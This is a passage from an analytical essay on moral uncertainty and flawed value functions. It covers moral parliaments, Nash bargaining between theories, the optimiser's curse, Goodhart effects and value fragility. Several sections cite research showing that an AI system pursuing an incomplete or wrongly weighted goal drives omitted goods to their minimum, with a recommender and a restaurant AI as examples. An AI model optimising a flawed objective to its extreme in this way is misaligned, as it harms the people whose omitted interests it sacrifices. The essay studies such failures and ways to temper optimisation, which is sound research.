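If the donor averages over hypotheses about w, a hypothesis with credence 0.001 can redirect all the money if the stakes are high enough. To prevent this, some philosophers give each theory an amount of influence that depends only on its credence. They imagine people who each believe one of the theories completely, and ask what those people would agree to do. Real people with different values make deals without first measuring their values in the same unit, so this approach might also avoid intertheoretic comparisons.

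### The moral parliament

In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), Nick Bostrom described a model he was developing with Toby Ord. Each moral theory is represented by delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. In Bostrom's example, someone has credence 0.9 in egoism and 0.1 in total utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates give way on most issues to win the few they care about most. The person might then give part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival, and otherwise live selfishly.

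Under ordinary majority voting, the egoists could win every vote and would have no reason to concede anything. Bostrom and Ord therefore have the delegates believe that the parliament decides by a lottery in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. The delegates never learn that the option with the most votes always wins.

Suppose 60 delegates favour option A and 40 favour option B. Each group values its own favourite at 1 and the other group's at 0, and both value a compromise, C, at 0.8. Under majority voting, the larger group takes A. But if the delegates expect a lottery weighted by votes, holding out for their favourites has an average value of 0.6 for the larger group and 0.4 for the smaller one, so both do better by voting for C.

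Newberry and Ord (2021) give a fuller account in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. The imaginary delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, but in fact the option with the most votes wins. Without this deception, the person would sometimes have to carry out an option that almost every delegate opposed. Members of a real parliament would soon notice the deception, but one can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't.

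In their main example, Kira is ordering dinner. She has credence 0.4 that only human welfare counts, which favours the pork pie. She has credence 0.3 that pigs count but clams don't, which favours the linguine with clams, and 0.1 that all animals count, which favours the lentil curry. The remaining 0.2 is in a theory that forbids pork and permits the other two dishes. My Favourite Theory picks the pie, and the rule of choosing the option most likely to be permissible picks the linguine. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably pick the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. This seems doubtful, since half the delegates are content with linguine and the ten who strongly object have little to offer them in a single vote.

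Such a dispute is hard to settle because the model leaves so much open. In a comment reproduced in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a forum thread that tried to formalise the idea, Bostrom acknowledged that he and Ord had no rule for setting the agenda. They also wanted to forbid blackmail between delegates but hadn't fully specified what that meant.

The parliament's choice can depend on which pair of options it votes on first. Suppose a person has equal credence in three theories. One ranks A above B above C, another B above C above A, and the third C above A above B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so no option beats both of the others. Newberry and Ord consider this dependence on voting order a major defect, and they suspect that specifying the parliament completely may be about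 as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

### Bargaining with a formula

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the voting and keep the bargaining. They use a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargains between people. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. For two theories, the person chooses the option A that maximises

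(CW₁(A) − d₁)^p₁ × (CW₂(A) − d₂)^p₂,

where CW₁(A) is A's choiceworthiness on the first theory, d₁ is the value of the disagreement point on that theory, and p₁ is the person's credence in it. Each bracket is a theory's gain from the agreement. Options that leave either theory worse off than disagreement are excluded.

Suppose someone has a budget of 100 to divide between two causes. They have credence 0.6 in a theory on which only the first cause has value and 0.4 in a theory on which only the second does. Each unit of money does as much good as the last. If x goes to the first cause, the outcome is worth x on the first theory and 100 − x on the second.

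My Favourite Theory gives everything to the first cause. So does maximising expected choiceworthiness, because 0.6x + 0.4(100 − x) = 40 + 0.2x, which is highest when x is 100. If the disagreement point is zero for both theories, the bargain maximises x^0.6 × (100 − x)^0.4, so x is 60. The product is then about 51, compared with 50 for an equal split and 0 for giving everything to one cause.

If the stakes on the second theory double, so that each unit spent on its cause is worth 2, the expected choiceworthiness becomes 0.6x + 0.8(100 − x) = 80 − 0.2x. Maximizing it now moves all 100 units to the second cause, but the bargain doesn't change.

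| Rule | Original stakes | Second theory's stakes doubled |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | 100 and 0 | 100 and 0 |
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | 100 and 0 | 0 and 100 |
| Bargaining from zero | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |

Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. Doubling every gain on one theory adds the same constant to every option's score, so it can't change which option scores highest.

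Because logarithms rise ever more slowly, the rule also favours options that do fairly well on every theory. Suppose two theories value option A at 10 and 1, option B at 1 and 10, and option C at 5 and 5. Whatever the credences and common scale, either A or B has a higher average than C. With equal credences and a disagreement point of zero, however, the bargain favours C, whose weighted product is 5, compared with about 3.2 for the others. The parliament can also find such compromises, which Newberry and Ord regard as an advantage.

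However, a coin toss between A and B has an expected value of 5.5 on both theories, so the bargaining formula ranks the toss above the compromise. In the budget example, it ranks the 60–40 split equal to a lottery that gives the whole 100 to the first cause with probability 0.6 and to the second otherwise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for the whole sum. If they are right, the formula doesn't capture what attracts people to splitting.

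In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, the kind that first normalises the theories. In the paper published in 2024, they leave open which of the two is better.

### Giving each theory a share of the budget

Some philanthropists already split their money this way. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy advocated "worldview diversification", which means putting substantial resources behind each worldview (a combination of moral and factual assumptions) that one finds plausible. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, the organisation's main funders have promised to give away billions of dollars in an apparently similar way, though the stated rationale is somewhat imprecise.

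If the first grants to a cause do the most good, even a donor with only one moral theory may eventually do better by switching to another cause. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Michael Plant (2022) looks for a justification for diversifying that would still apply if each grant to a cause did as much good as the last. He proposes dividing one's money and time among imaginary sub-agents, in proportion to one's credence in their theories, and letting them trade.

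For example, someone might have credence 0.6 in a theory on which preventing human extinction matters most and 0.4 in one on which reducing poverty does. Each theory is represented by a sub-agent with a share of the person's resources proportional to that credence. Neither sub-agent would gain from a deal, so each spends its share on its own cause. A religion in which the person has almost no credence gets almost nothing, no matter how many souls would be at stake if it were true. Someone with credence 0.1 in Peter Singer's demanding view gives away about a tenth of what they have, or slightly more. Plant tentatively prefers this approach to maximising expected choiceworthiness.

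Splitting can also be wasteful. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is evenly divided between total utilitarianism, which favours funding fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, on which it is wrong to create people, which favours funding contraception. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the outcome is worth

10f − 10c + 3m

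on the first theory and

−10f + 10c + 3m

on the second. If each sub-agent funds its favourite charity, the two donations cancel out and both theories value the result at 0. If they agree to fund malaria prevention, both value it at 3. The proportional split is therefore only the disagreement point, and the sub-agents move away from it when they can both gain.

When an agent can't divide a resource, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each sub-agent a lottery ticket instead. Suppose 10 giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and both shafts are about to flood. Someone gives equal credence to Singer's view, on which each animal counts equally, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

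| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft, which saves six giraffes and 12 canaries | 18 | 9 |
| Even lottery between the first two | 15 | 7.5 |

Both sub-agents prefer blocking neither shaft to taking their chances in the lottery, so they agree on it. (Kaczmarek and colleagues give its values as 16 and 8, a slip that doesn't affect the result.) But often no such deal exists. If someone has credence 0.1 that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, the lottery gives a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They suggest the person could instead do whatever the lottery is most likely to select. Without a deal, this amounts to choosing the option most likely to be right, whatever the stakes.

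Harry Lloyd (2022), in a paper for the Happier Lives Institute, develops the comparison with a market. Each theory's agent owns a share of the person's money and working hours. Kathleen, for instance, is unsure whether global health or climate change matters more. On the climate theory, the world most needs her research, while on the health theory it most needs her donations. The climate agent therefore buys working hours from the health agent and pays with its own money and wages. Kathleen spends more of her career on climate research than she would if she divided her time by credence alone, and all her donations go to global health.

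Lloyd sets the terms of such trades by having the agents name their favourite deals, then gradually lengthen their lists until one deal appears on all of them. If one agent ranks the deals X, Y, Z, another Z, Y, X and a third Y, X, Z, they settle on Y. He prefers this method to Nash's formula, which requires every theory to treat risk in the standard way. His method uses only rankings, so it works for more theories. But adding near-copies of one deal can change the result, as it can under the Borda Rule.

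### Stakes that a bargain can't register

The bargain resists fanaticism because it ignores how much is at stake on one theory compared with another, but sometimes a person should consider exactly that. One objection in the forum thread describes someone who faces a single decision, perhaps on their deathbed. Option A is vastly worse than B on one theory but slightly better on the other, which is slightly more probable. The delegates have nothing else to trade, so A wins. Another participant suggested that the delegates could negotiate before knowing which decisions will come up, which would let them trade influence over many possible choices.

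Trades between decisions allow some sensitivity to stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to preventing extinction or to helping homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one but strongly favours preventing extinction. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing but only slightly favours helping the homeless.

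| Combination | Utilitarianism | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats the two decisions together, bargaining leads her to the second combination, a compromise that is nearly the best on both theories. If she takes them one at a time, there is nothing to trade, and she should toss a coin for each. She might then kill someone and help the homeless, which both theories rate far below the compromise. Maximising expected choiceworthiness leads to the compromise either way.

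Jenny could avoid the problem by making one decision about her whole life, but nobody can plan that far ahead. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that a person's options are the plans they can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both matters at once, so she should treat them together. This solves her problem, but a person who learns of the second decision only after making the first can still end up with a bad combination.

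### The choice of disagreement point

Because the bargaining is imaginary, there is no fact about what will happen if the talks fail, as there usually is when people bargain, so we have to stipulate an outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider using doing nothing, the worst available outcome on each theory, or a lottery in which each theory's chance of dictating the choice equals the person's credence in it.

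In the budget example, each cause gets its amount at the disagreement point plus a share of what is left over. If the first cause would get 30 without an agreement and the second would get nothing, the remaining 70 splits into 42 and 28, so the final amounts are 72 and 28. If the second cause would get the 30 instead, the final amounts are 42 and 58, even though the credences and theories are the same.

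The wrong disagreement point can even bring fanaticism back. Suppose the person has credence 0.99 in the first theory and 0.01 in the second. If disagreement is worth zero to both theories, bargaining gives the first cause 99. But if disagreement is worth −9,900 to the first theory and still zero to the second, the whole budget goes to the second cause, because the first theory's representative would accept even the worst deal to avoid disagreement.

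Attitudes to risk also affect how the budget is divided. Lloyd supposes that the theory with credence 0.6 is averse to risk and values a share h of the budget at √h, while the other theory is risk-neutral. If the disagreement point is the lottery, the risk-averse theory's cause gets only about half the money, because its representative gives up some of its share to avoid the chance of getting nothing. If the disagreement point is zero, it gets about 43%. (Lloyd reports half in both cases.) It is hard to see why a moral theory should get less money because it is averse to risk.

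When an agent can divide the resource, Kaczmarek and colleagues, like Lloyd, use the proportional split as the disagreement point. This is less arbitrary, since each sub-agent keeps what it owns unless it agrees to a trade. But the 60–40 split then comes from the assumption about ownership rather than from the bargaining, so the approach gives no independent reason to think that credence entitles a theory to a share of the budget.

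### How the bargain counts theories

My Favourite Theory can give a different verdict when a person splits one theory into two similar versions. The parliament mostly avoids this, because ninety utilitarian delegates have ninety votes whether they form one party or ten. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula avoids it too. If a theory with weight 0.4 is split into two versions with weight 0.2 each, and both make the same gain from a deal, multiplying their gains, each raised to the power 0.2, gives the gain raised to the power 0.4, the same as for the undivided theory.

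Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's original formula, which leaves out the exponents, and consider the difference unimportant for their purposes. But omitting the exponents can change the result. Suppose two theories have equal credence and a deal would produce 12 units of gain to divide between them. The product is highest when each gets 6. If the person then splits the second theory into two identical versions, its gain appears twice in the product, and the best division becomes 4 for the first theory and 8 for the second. With the exponents restored, the split doesn't affect the division.

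### Implementations in machine ethics

Machine-ethics researchers have built some of these rules into software. In an early example, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents by trial and error on simple grid-world versions of the trolley problem. They gave each moral theory an equal budget of votes to cast for or against actions as a situation unfolded, and scaled the votes by credence. A separate learner cast each theory's votes and was trained to get the best results by that theory's standards. They called this Nash voting, after the Nash equilibrium, in which no participant can do better by changing strategy alone, rather than after Nash's bargaining solution.

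The learners voted tactically. One that only slightly preferred an action might spend its entire budget on it, so the system could miss a good compromise that was nobody's first choice. A learner also had no reason to spend less when little was at stake. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore tried calculating the votes directly from how each theory valued the actions, normalised by the average variance over the situations the agent might encounter. These votes reflected the theories' real preferences, but the method was more sensitive to adding irrelevant options.

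In more recent work, Szabo and Modgil adjust credences to the situation. One of their methods is deliberately cautious and gives little weight to a theory that fits the situation badly, however much credence the designer had in it. This method averages theories and involves no bargaining, but it is relevant to agents whose theories are reliable only in certain areas.

### Proportional shares for rough models

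The donor's hypotheses about w all use the same unit, so there is little reason to settle between them by bargaining. Suppose the donor can divide the money freely between the two projects, and has credence 0.3 that w is 2, 0.4 that it is 4 and 0.3 that it is 6. Only the first hypothesis favours the malaria project, so a proportional split gives that project 30%. This split yields 57 years of healthy life on average, compared with 60 if everything goes to the labour project. If the donor replaced w = 2 with w = 2.9, the malaria project would still get 30%, even though the two projects are almost equally good at that value. Ecoffet and Lehman, following MacAskill's earlier work, recommend averaging over comparable theories first and treating the result as one theory, which would remove the need for bargaining in the donor's case.

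Bargaining has more to offer when someone's models of value, such as a health score and a rough theory of rights, have no common unit. Rough models usually come with rough credences. Under a proportional split, an error of 0.1 in a credence moves only a tenth of the budget, whereas under averaging it can move all of it. This matters less when the models share a unit, because averaging then switches between projects when they are about equally good in expectation. Without a common unit, a person can't tell how much they would lose by a mistaken switch, so the case for changing the allocation gradually is stronger.

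The size of each share is harder to justify. Plant's sub-agents and Lloyd's property owners are certain of their theories, but nobody is certain of a model they know to be false. If credence 0.6 in the health score only means that it is probably the closest to the truth of the models on the list, it might get a 60% share and still be badly wrong about the choice at hand. It would make more sense to set the shares separately for each kind of decision, so that the health score has a large share in decisions about hospitals and little or none in decisions about prisons. But within one decision, a model needs the same weight for every option. Otherwise a person could reject an option that is better on all their models, as Szabo and Modgil's robot did.

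A bargain also can't protect anything that all the models leave out. If neither the health score nor the theory of rights counts schooling, their representatives will give up any amount of it for a small gain to both. A person who suspects such an omission could keep part of the budget out of the bargain.

They could spend some of that money on improving the models, but the sub-agents are poor judges of whether to do so. Plant describes a philanthropist with credence 0.4 in one theory and 0.6 in another who expects that studying moral philosophy would bring both to 0.5. The first theory's sub-agent would support the study and the second's would oppose it (Plant has them the other way round). Each would consider only its share of the budget, since neither believes it has anything to learn. Plant suggests adding some undecided sub-agents. If all of a person's models are rough, the undecided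 sub-agents might need to be the majority, because further study would aim to replace the models, and every sub-agent committed to one of them would vote against that.

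## How errors in a value function affect choices

Whichever rule the donor uses to combine their models of value, they rank projects by an overall score that will contain errors. How much these errors worsen the donor's choice depends on the kind of error and on how widely the donor searches for the highest score.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a donor gives each project a score equal to its true value plus a random error. True values and errors are independent, and both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A project that scores 2 may be unusually good, or the donor may have overestimated it. Because true values vary as much as errors do, each explanation accounts for half the score on average, so the project's expected true value is 1. The donor should likewise halve any other score.

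If the donor funds the project with the highest score, the average results are:

| Projects compared | Score of the chosen project | Its true value | True value of the best project on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The donor gains by comparing more projects, since the one they choose from 1,000 is about twice as good as the one they choose from ten. But the gap between what they expect and what they get also doubles, from 1.1 to 2.3. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect.

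The disappointment comes from choosing the highest score, because projects near the top of the list are disproportionately ones the donor has overestimated. This happens even though no individual score is biased. If the donor picked a project at random, they would be as likely to underestimate it as to overestimate it.

Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let A be the project with the highest score and B the one that is truly best. A's score is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so the donor's overestimate of A is at least as large as the overestimate of B. Which project is truly best doesn't depend on the errors, so the overestimate of B averages zero. The overestimate of A therefore averages zero or more.

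The disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good. In Smith and Winkler's example, three options are all worth zero and the errors are as large as the donor's. The highest score averages 0.85, or 1.54 with ten such options. If one option is far better than the rest, it will usually have the highest score despite the errors, and there is little disappointment.

Errors that several options share also cause less disappointment, but they can be harder to notice. If the donor has set w too high, every project that frees people gets an inflated score. This may do no harm when the donor chooses among ten such projects that free equally many people. But when the donor compares them with malaria projects, all ten move up the list together, and adding more projects of either kind won't reveal the mistake.

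### Discounting high scores

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each score with a prior estimate, an approach they call "disciplined skepticism". With bell curves, the expected true value of a project is

average + (score − average) × T / (T + E),

where T is the variance of true values and E is the variance of the errors. In the donor's case T and E are equal, so the fraction is one half.

If all the scores are equally reliable, this lowers the donor's expectations without changing their choice, because it leaves the projects in the same order. It can change the choice when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose projects add 30 healthy years on average. The malaria project scores 50, and its error variance is a quarter of the variance of true values. The labour project scores 60, but its error variance is twice the variance of true values, because nobody is sure what freedom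 is worth. The malaria project's expected value is 30 + 20 × 0.8 = 46, and the labour project's is 30 + 30 × 1/3 = 40, so the donor should choose the malaria project.

Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities for such a calculation would come from. For factual estimates, the donor can sometimes check how far earlier forecasts were from the results. They have no such record for values, because nobody observes how much a person's freedom is worth. They could check how much their own estimates of w have changed, but that would measure only how much they have changed their mind.

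The calculation also depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose each score has a 1% chance of containing a blunder that adds 10 to it, such as a misplaced decimal point or a serious misjudgement about what matters. With ten projects there is probably no blunder, and the chosen project is worth about 1.0 on average. With 100 projects there is a 63% chance of at least one blunder, in which case a project with a blunder nearly always gets the top score. The average value of the chosen project falls to about 0.8, so the donor would do better to consider only ten projects. With 1,000 projects the average rises to about 1.1, which is still less than half of what it would be without blunders.

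A donor who knew how common blunders were could allow for them. A score of 4 is almost certainly free of blunders, so the donor would estimate the true value at 2. A score of 10 almost certainly contains one, so the estimate would be about 0. Past a certain point, a higher score is a reason to check the calculation before acting on it.

### Leaving out a good

A score that omits something valuable causes a different problem. Suppose the donor has a budget of 100, and spends a on health and b on schooling. The true value of the result is

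√a + √b,

so each extra unit of money does less good than the last. But the donor's score counts only √a.

The donor maximises this score by spending everything on health, but that allocation has a true value of only 10. An even split would have been worth 2 × √50, or about 14.1. Discounting the score doesn't help, because half of √a is highest at the same point as √a.

The loss is much larger if health and schooling are each useless without the other. If the true value is √(a × b), where a and b are the amounts spent on health and schooling, an even split of 100 is worth 50 and spending everything on health is worth 0.

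Suppose the donor suspects that schooling matters and gives it weight k, so they maximise √a + k√b. The best split then gives schooling k² units of money for every unit that goes to health.

| Weight on schooling | Health and schooling | True value if the goods add | True value if they multiply | True value if schooling is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 and 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 99 and 1 | 10.9 | 9.9 | 9.95 |
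| 0.5 | 80 and 20 | 13.4 | 40 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 50 and 50 | 14.1 | 50 | 7.1 |

With a weight of one half on schooling, the donor gets most of the available value whether the goods add or multiply, and loses about 11% if schooling is worthless. Even a weight of 0.1 makes a large difference if the goods multiply, and the donor loses only half a percent if schooling is worthless. Someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness would choose the 80–20 split if they had credence 0.5 that schooling and health add and count equally, and 0.5 that schooling counts for nothing.

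Getting this protection at little loss depends on diminishing returns. If the donor's score were a + 0.5b, with no diminishing returns, they would still spend everything on health, and the result would be worth nothing if the goods actually multiply. The protection also extends only to goods that the donor can name.

### Goodhart effects

Economists know a related problem as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of a university department that measures its research success by its number of publications. At first, trying to publish more makes the department more successful. Eventually its members publish many versions of the same paper, and the number keeps rising while the research gets worse.

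The budget example follows the same pattern. Suppose the donor currently spends 20 on health and 80 on schooling. Moving money to health until the split is even raises the score from 4.5 to 7.1 and the true value from 13.4 to 14.1. After that, the score keeps rising but the true value falls. With 80 on health and 20 on schooling, the score is 8.9 and the true value is back at 13.4. Pushing the score to its maximum of 10 lowers the true value to 10, or from 40 to 0 if the goods multiply. This is *extremal* Goodhart, in which a score is a good guide over the range where people normally use it but fails when pushed to an extreme.

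Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result for an AI system whose designers gave it an incomplete goal. They assume that resources are limited and that more of each good is better. If the system settles on an outcome that maximises its goal, every good the goal omits will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could shift some resources from an omitted good to an included one and score higher.

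One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its true value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but the designers include only the first two in the goal. The sum of all four rises for a while, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two they include.

They also give conditions under which optimising an incomplete goal makes things worse without limit. Neth finds these conditions unsatisfactory, partly because they exclude any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. The theorem also guarantees harm only if an omitted good can fall far enough. In Neth's example, total value is happiness plus beauty, and someone who maximises happiness alone ends up with a total of about 4.25. They are worse off if they started with 3 of each, a total of 6, but better off if they started with 2 of each,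 a total of 4.

Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted good is currently above its minimum and every outcome that reduces it to its minimum is worse than the present one. When it holds, maximising the score eventually does more harm than leaving things alone. The condition seems plausible for many things people care about, but it compares the present only with the end of the process. A donor who can move only a small part of the world's money may never get near that end.

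### Scores that include everything but are still wrong

A score can include every good and still lead to a bad choice. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider scores that rise with every good but trade goods off at the wrong rates. If the true value is 2a + b and the score is a + 2b, someone who maximizes the score with 100 units to divide between a and b will put them all into b, for a true value of 100 out of a possible 200.

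Cross and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a restaurant and whose score rises with both the number of meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. That score could still be highest when the system serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody. They also prove a general result. If no good in an outcome can increase without another decreasing, then some score that rises with every good will lead to that outcome or to others no better, however little the outcome is worth.

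A score that is correct for nearly every option can still be dangerous. In another of their examples, two trains approach a junction with two switches, which have four possible settings. The score is correct for three of the settings but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains crash. The number of settings grows exponentially with the number of switches, so in a large network the score could be wrong for only a tiny fraction of them, and choosing the highest-scoring setting could still cause a crash.

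These results show that disastrous scores exist but, as Cross and colleagues make clear, not how common they are. Estimating that requires knowing which errors are likely. Assuming that people or learning systems tend towards simple scores isn't enough, because simplicity can be measured in many ways, and the choice of measure can make the probability of disaster as high or low as one likes.

Small errors do little harm if they are small everywhere. Suppose the donor's score is never more than 5 healthy years away from the truth for any project. At worst, they underrate the best project by 5 and overrate the one they choose by 5, so they lose at most 10 years. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the work by Cross and colleagues, accepts that such a guarantee would exclude the worst outcomes but doubts that anyone could provide it. A donor who has checked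 the score on ordinary projects knows very little about how accurate it is for projects unlike those, and a wide search is likely to lead to such projects.

### Value fragility

In a 2009 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, called human values "fragile". In one of his examples, a powerful AI system has every human value except the dislike of boredom, and the future it shapes might contain one excellent experience, repeated endlessly. Value fragility is the more general claim that a future optimised hard for values slightly different from one's own would be worth little by one's own standards.

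Joe Carlsmith distinguishes this from the claim that people with slightly different attitudes would end up with different values after reflection. Either claim could be true without the other. Nearly everyone might reach the same values, but anyone who got them slightly wrong would create a worthless future. It might also be that people would reach different values, but each would be fairly happy with a future that others had designed. If both claims are true, a person should expect little from almost anybody else's ideal future, and should also worry about their own if they design it before they finish reflecting.

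Carlsmith leaves open whether value fragility is true. He thinks it is important to the argument that the optimisation is somewhat extreme, though he doesn't know how extreme it has to be. For example, people who pursue average or total utilitarianism in a modest way will often do the same things. This is a fairer comparison than Clippy, the imaginary AI that wants only paperclips. Clippy seems to show that even mild optimisation is enough, because people get almost nothing they want from a moderately ambitious paperclip factory, but its values are very different from human ones.

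The range of options seems to matter as much as the effort. Someone who can only improve the lives of a fixed group of people will make the same choices under total and average utilitarianism. But if they can also choose between creating a billion people with a welfare of 100 each and a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each, total utilitarianism favours the trillion, whose combined welfare is ten times as high, while average utilitarianism favours the billion, whose average welfare is a hundred times as high. The theories themselves have not changed, but they now recommend different choices because the person has more power.

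It is also uncertain whether anyone will ever optimise so intensely. Carlsmith points out that an agent might get 99% of what it wants from a small share of the available resources and have little reason to fight over the rest. Some of its values, such as honesty, might also concern how it acts rather than what the universe contains, and it is unclear what optimising a universe for honesty would mean.

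### Value as a product of factors

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill defend a related view in Forethought's essay *No Easy Eutopia*. They call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best that humanity could realistically achieve. They argue that few futures meet this standard unless people deliberately aim for them, even if humanity survives, becomes rich and avoids obvious disasters.

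A future's value may be the product of several largely independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Similarly, severe depression can make someone's life go badly even if they have good health, close friends and enough money. If six factors have values of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78 but their product is only 0.02.

In one toy model, the value of the future is the product of several factors, each independently and equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected value of the future is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only about 0.034, while one in the top thousandth is worth about 0.48. A future that does fairly well on every factor therefore still falls far short of the maximum value of 1.

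The model is sensitive to its assumptions. If each of the five factors lies between 0.5 and 1, the expected value is 0.75⁵, or about 0.24. The factors also may not be independent, since a society that gets one right might be wise enough to get most of the others right. If all five factors in the original model always had the same value, the expected value would be 1/6, more than five times as high as when they are independent. Goods may not multiply at all, since a future without much diversity seems worse than one with plenty of it, but not worthless.

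Extreme fragility would also give people less reason to work on any particular flaw. If value were the product of 100 independent factors, correcting one of them would almost certainly still leave a future worth next to nothing. With five factors, correcting one can be very worthwhile, especially if the other four are already close to right.

Moorhouse and MacAskill have another argument, which doesn't depend on multiplication. On some views, value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a flourishing civilisation limited to our own would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Other views place an upper limit on how much value humanity can add. If such a view counts good and bad things separately, a vast civilisation could come close to the limit for good things and still lose more than half of its value because of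 a tiny proportion of bad ones. They find that a mostly great future is easy to reach only on views that set a low limit and let good things cancel out bad ones before applying it, and they consider such views implausible.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define value in a way that makes their conclusion harder to accept. On their definition, if a future is less than half as good as the best one, then an even chance of the best future or extinction is better than having that future for certain. Many people would refuse this gamble if the alternative were a peaceful world full of happy, free people. Moorhouse and MacAskill recognise that this is counterintuitive, and suggest that people may judge an attainable future to be nearly perfect for the same reason that they expect a pay rise to make them content.

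Anyone unsure whether to accept the conclusion needs to compare the stakes across moral views. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a cautious plan with a 90% chance of a pleasant but limited future, and an ambitious plan with a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. The cautious plan is far better if the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on every view. The ambitious plan is far better on another comparison that they also find plausible. So even if the argument for fragility is sound, it doesn't settle how much risk to take for a better future.

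### Optimising less

If optimising a score to its extreme causes problems, one response is to optimise less strongly. Holden Karnofsky has argued that maximising is dangerous for anyone who might be even slightly wrong about what to maximise, and that people should temper it with moderation and a variety of values.

Carlsmith raises a puzzle about this advice, since "less optimised" sounds like "worse". A less optimised plan would be worse if the score were correct. A comment on the forum essay *Don't Over-Optimize Things* distinguishes how thoroughly someone searches for the highest-scoring plan from how good the chosen plan is. When the score is flawed, a less thorough search can produce a better plan. In the budget example, a donor who starts at 20–80 and stops at 90% of the maximum score spends 81 on health and 19 on schooling. If the goods multiply, that is worth about 39 out of 50,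 whereas continuing to the maximum score would have reduced the value to zero.

One way to search less thoroughly is to use Jessica Taylor's "quantiliser", which picks at random from some top fraction of the options. Cross and colleagues recommend it as an alternative to maximising. Suppose the donor picks at random from the ten highest-scoring projects out of 100. If the scores contain only ordinary random errors, the chosen project is worth about 1.2 on average, compared with 1.8 for the project with the highest score. If one score in a hundred contains a blunder, the random pick is worth about 1.1 on average and the top project about 0.8. Picking at random therefore gives up some value when there are no blunders in return for protection against them. It protects less well against leaving a good out of the scores, since all ten of the top projects may lack that good.

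Ben-Haim discusses setting a minimum and choosing the option that can withstand the largest errors without falling below it. For a single project, this tolerance is the margin above the minimum divided by the typical size of the error. Suppose the donor wants at least 40 healthy years. The malaria project scores 50 with a typical error of 5, so it can withstand an error twice the typical size. The labour project scores 60 with a typical error of 15, so it can withstand one only 1.3 times the typical size, and the donor chooses malaria. With a minimum of 55, the malaria project falls short even without an error, and the donor chooses the labour project. The method doesn't require probabilities, but the choice of minimum strongly affects the result.

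Neth's version, "chill optimization", is to keep improving the score until things seem to be getting worse, then stop and look for a better score. This requires less knowledge than measuring true value, since one only needs to know whether it is rising or falling. Even that can be difficult, because the harm may appear years later. Something unrelated may also be making things worse, so a donor who stopped at the first bad sign might abandon a good project.

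One could also leave everything outside the score unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the omitted goods don't change, any gain measured by a suitable score is a real gain. In the budget example, the donor could keep schooling at its current level and spend only new money on health. But this requires knowing which goods the score omits. Otherwise the donor has to avoid changing anything much, which would keep them from doing much good.

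### Keeping options open

People can also correct their scores as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse what happens when designers regularly replace the system's goal. Each new goal includes the good where extra resources currently add the most value and the good where they add the least. The system trades these two against each other while everything else stays fixed. They prove that, under their assumptions, this leads to the best possible outcome. Neth objects that the designers would need to measure every good and know how much each one matters at every stage, in which case they would have little need for an incomplete score.

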